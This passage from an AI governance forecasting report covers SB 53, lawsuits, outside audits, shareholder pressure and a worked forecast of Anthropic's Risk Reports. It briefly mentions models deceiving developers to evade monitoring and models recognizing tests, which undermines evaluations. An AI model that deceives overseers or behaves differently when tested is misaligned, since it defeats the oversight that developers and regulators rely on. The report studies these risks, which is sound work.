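The older laws may also cover conduct that SB 53's reporting rules do not. A loss of control is a reportable incident under SB 53 if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, it generally has to involve catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Many of the 80 cases may have met none of these conditions.

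If California wins, breaking a safety promise will become legally riskier for every developer in the state. Companies could respond by improving their safety practice. They could also give fewer assurances, since Bonta's case relies partly on what OpenAI told the public. An observer could check OpenAI's response by comparing how it contains test models with how it describes that containment over the next year. If only the descriptions change, the suit will have closed the gap by weakening OpenAI's claims rather than improving its containment.

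### Staff, evaluators and shareholders

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their employers would struggle to replace them, but the signers asked the government to act and gained no new authority at work. The letter probably does more to make regulation likely than to change who can delay a release. If signers refused to work on a particular model and their employer changed its plans, that would be stronger evidence of influence.

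Employees can also help regulators by reporting violations, but SB 53's special protections cover only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer who trains models and notices a broken promise may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

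Outside evaluators could provide the inspection that SB 53 lacks. In September 2026, California passed two laws on outside evaluation. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved verifiers, with criteria due by 1 May 2027, and AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029 (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Neither law requires a developer to hire a verifier or auditor. Under SB 813, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues. That gives developers a reason to get audited, but judges may accept the procedure without asking whether it worked, as Edelman found in employment law.

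Governor Gavin Newsom wants to go further. In September, *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) began a review of the state's AI safety rules, and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the results on 18 November. The recommendations include baseline standards written by the state, compulsory independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and power to order an emergency shutdown. Together these would provide a legal minimum and someone to check that developers meet it. They are not yet law, and Newsom leaves office in January. Moses points out that a California bill normally takes effect the January after it passes unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed it up. Ordinary legislation passed in 2027 would therefore apply from 2028.

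Congress could also remove these pressures by passing a law that overrides SB 53. In its policy proposals, Anthropic says Congress should not override state law without a federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic proposes.

Anthropic's stock market listing adds pressure from shareholders, which could help close the gap or widen it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty protects directors who accept a costly delay for safety, but it doesn't require them to accept one. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance, and most of those shareholders presumably bought shares to make money.

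Listed companies also face lawsuits from investors over misleading statements. If Anthropic's share price fell after news that it had ignored a safety promise, investors could argue that the promise had deceived them. The company can protect itself by keeping its promises or by making vaguer ones. Its lawyers may find vaguer promises easier, so the wording of its next few policies is worth watching. Anthropic listed too recently for there to be much evidence yet.

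### A worked forecast: Anthropic's Risk Reports

A forecast should name one commitment, because a company may improve on one promise while retreating from another. This forecast concerns Anthropic's commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The last report came out in August 2026, so the next is due by the end of February 2027.

The gap is in the reports' content. METR was not confident that the methods behind the August report would have detected a higher risk. The next report will probably arrive on time, with perhaps 95% likelihood, but that forecast has little bearing on this problem.

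The question is where the gap will stand on 31 August 2027. The forecast uses whichever of the first two events happens first.

- Upward: an outside evaluator with access to the unredacted report publishes a finding that Anthropic's methods would probably have detected a substantially higher risk from misalignment.
- Downward: Anthropic changes its policy so that reports may come less often than every six months, or no longer have to cover risky internal models, assess overall risk or explain its decisions.
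- Open: neither happens.

Inspection is strong by industry standards because METR has access to the company and is free to publish its risk analysis. Insiders have some authority, since the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review. Penalties are weak because the policy is voluntary. Compliance is difficult, and money alone may not solve the problem, because models are increasingly able to recognize tests.

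For the downward estimate, Anthropic's record gives a starting point. It loosened its policy in three of its updates between September 2023 and December 2026, or about once every 13 months. At that rate, one would expect about 0.7 loosenings in the next nine months. If a quarter of loosenings affected the Risk Reports (a guess), the chance of at least one would be:

1 − e^(−0.7 × 0.25) ≈ 16%

The listing may make Anthropic's lawyers want shorter and vaguer reports. But weakening the reports would save little work, because Williams and Freund find the reports' contents broadly similar to what SB 53 and the EU's Code already require companies to give regulators. These two considerations roughly cancel out, so the downward estimate is 15%.

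The upward estimate is based on METR's reviews in March, May and October, which all found weaknesses in Anthropic's methods, even where METR accepted the conclusion. With no successes in these three attempts, a common rule of thumb (add one success and one failure) gives a one-in-five chance of success. Anthropic will probably publish at least one more report before the deadline, and METR's better access should help it suggest repairs. However, stronger models will be harder to test, so the upward estimate stays at 20%.

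That leaves a 65% chance that the gap stays open. Without large penalties or a known technical solution, inspection should provide better information about the gap before it closes the gap.

Some events before the deadline should change these numbers.

| Event | Revision |
|---|---|
| No Risk Report by the end of February 2027 | Raise downward to about 35% |
| METR loses access, or Anthropic blocks a finding | Raise downward to about 40% |
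| California's criteria for verifiers, due 1 May, require them to measure how many planted faults a test catches | Raise upward to about 25% |
| Anthropic publishes such a measurement for its own alignment tests, with good results | Raise upward to about 45% |

If either of the first two outcomes occurs by 31 August 2027, the most likely prediction will have been wrong. A downward result while METR still had full access would especially undermine the reasoning, because it would mean close inspection had not protected even a promise that was fairly easy to keep.

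A single outcome can't show that 65% was the wrong probability. To judge a forecaster, add up the squared differences between each probability and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. If the gap stays open, this forecast scores:

(0.65 − 1)² + (0.20 − 0)² + (0.15 − 0)² ≈ 0.19

The forecast would score about 1.09 if the gap closed upward and 1.19 if it closed downward. Giving each outcome one-third would score 0.67 whatever happened. Over a dozen commitments at several companies, a forecaster who uses the theories should average well below 0.67. Otherwise, the theories are not improving the forecasts.

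### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to treat a new policy as a change in practice. A respectable framework is now easy to write. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the EU's Code, is in the public domain, so any developer can fill in the placeholders. A new framework should change a forecast only if it changes what staff must do, who can stop them, or who will find out if they don't comply.

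Forecasters can also easily mistake a smaller gap for progress when the company has only weakened its commitment. xAI's final framework changed "would" to "may" in its language on shutting down dangerous systems, which left the company fewer ways to break its word.

A forecast should weigh a new law, proposal or lawsuit by its chance of changing what a company does before the deadline. People often treat such announcements as already enforceable, but as of December 2026, the RAISE Act is not yet in force, Newsom's proposals are recommendations, and Bonta's complaint contains allegations.

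A large maximum fine can lead forecasters to overestimate deterrence. If regulators have a 1% chance of detecting a violation, a $600 million fine has an expected cost of $6 million, and a company may prefer to take the risk. Better inspection could do more to close the gap than a higher maximum fine.

Forecasters tend to reinterpret their predictions once they know the result. Almost any policy change makes some rules stricter and others looser, as version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy did, so someone who predicted only that the company would "improve" could claim success. Writing down the commitment, the deadline and the evidence that will count makes a prediction much harder to reinterpret.
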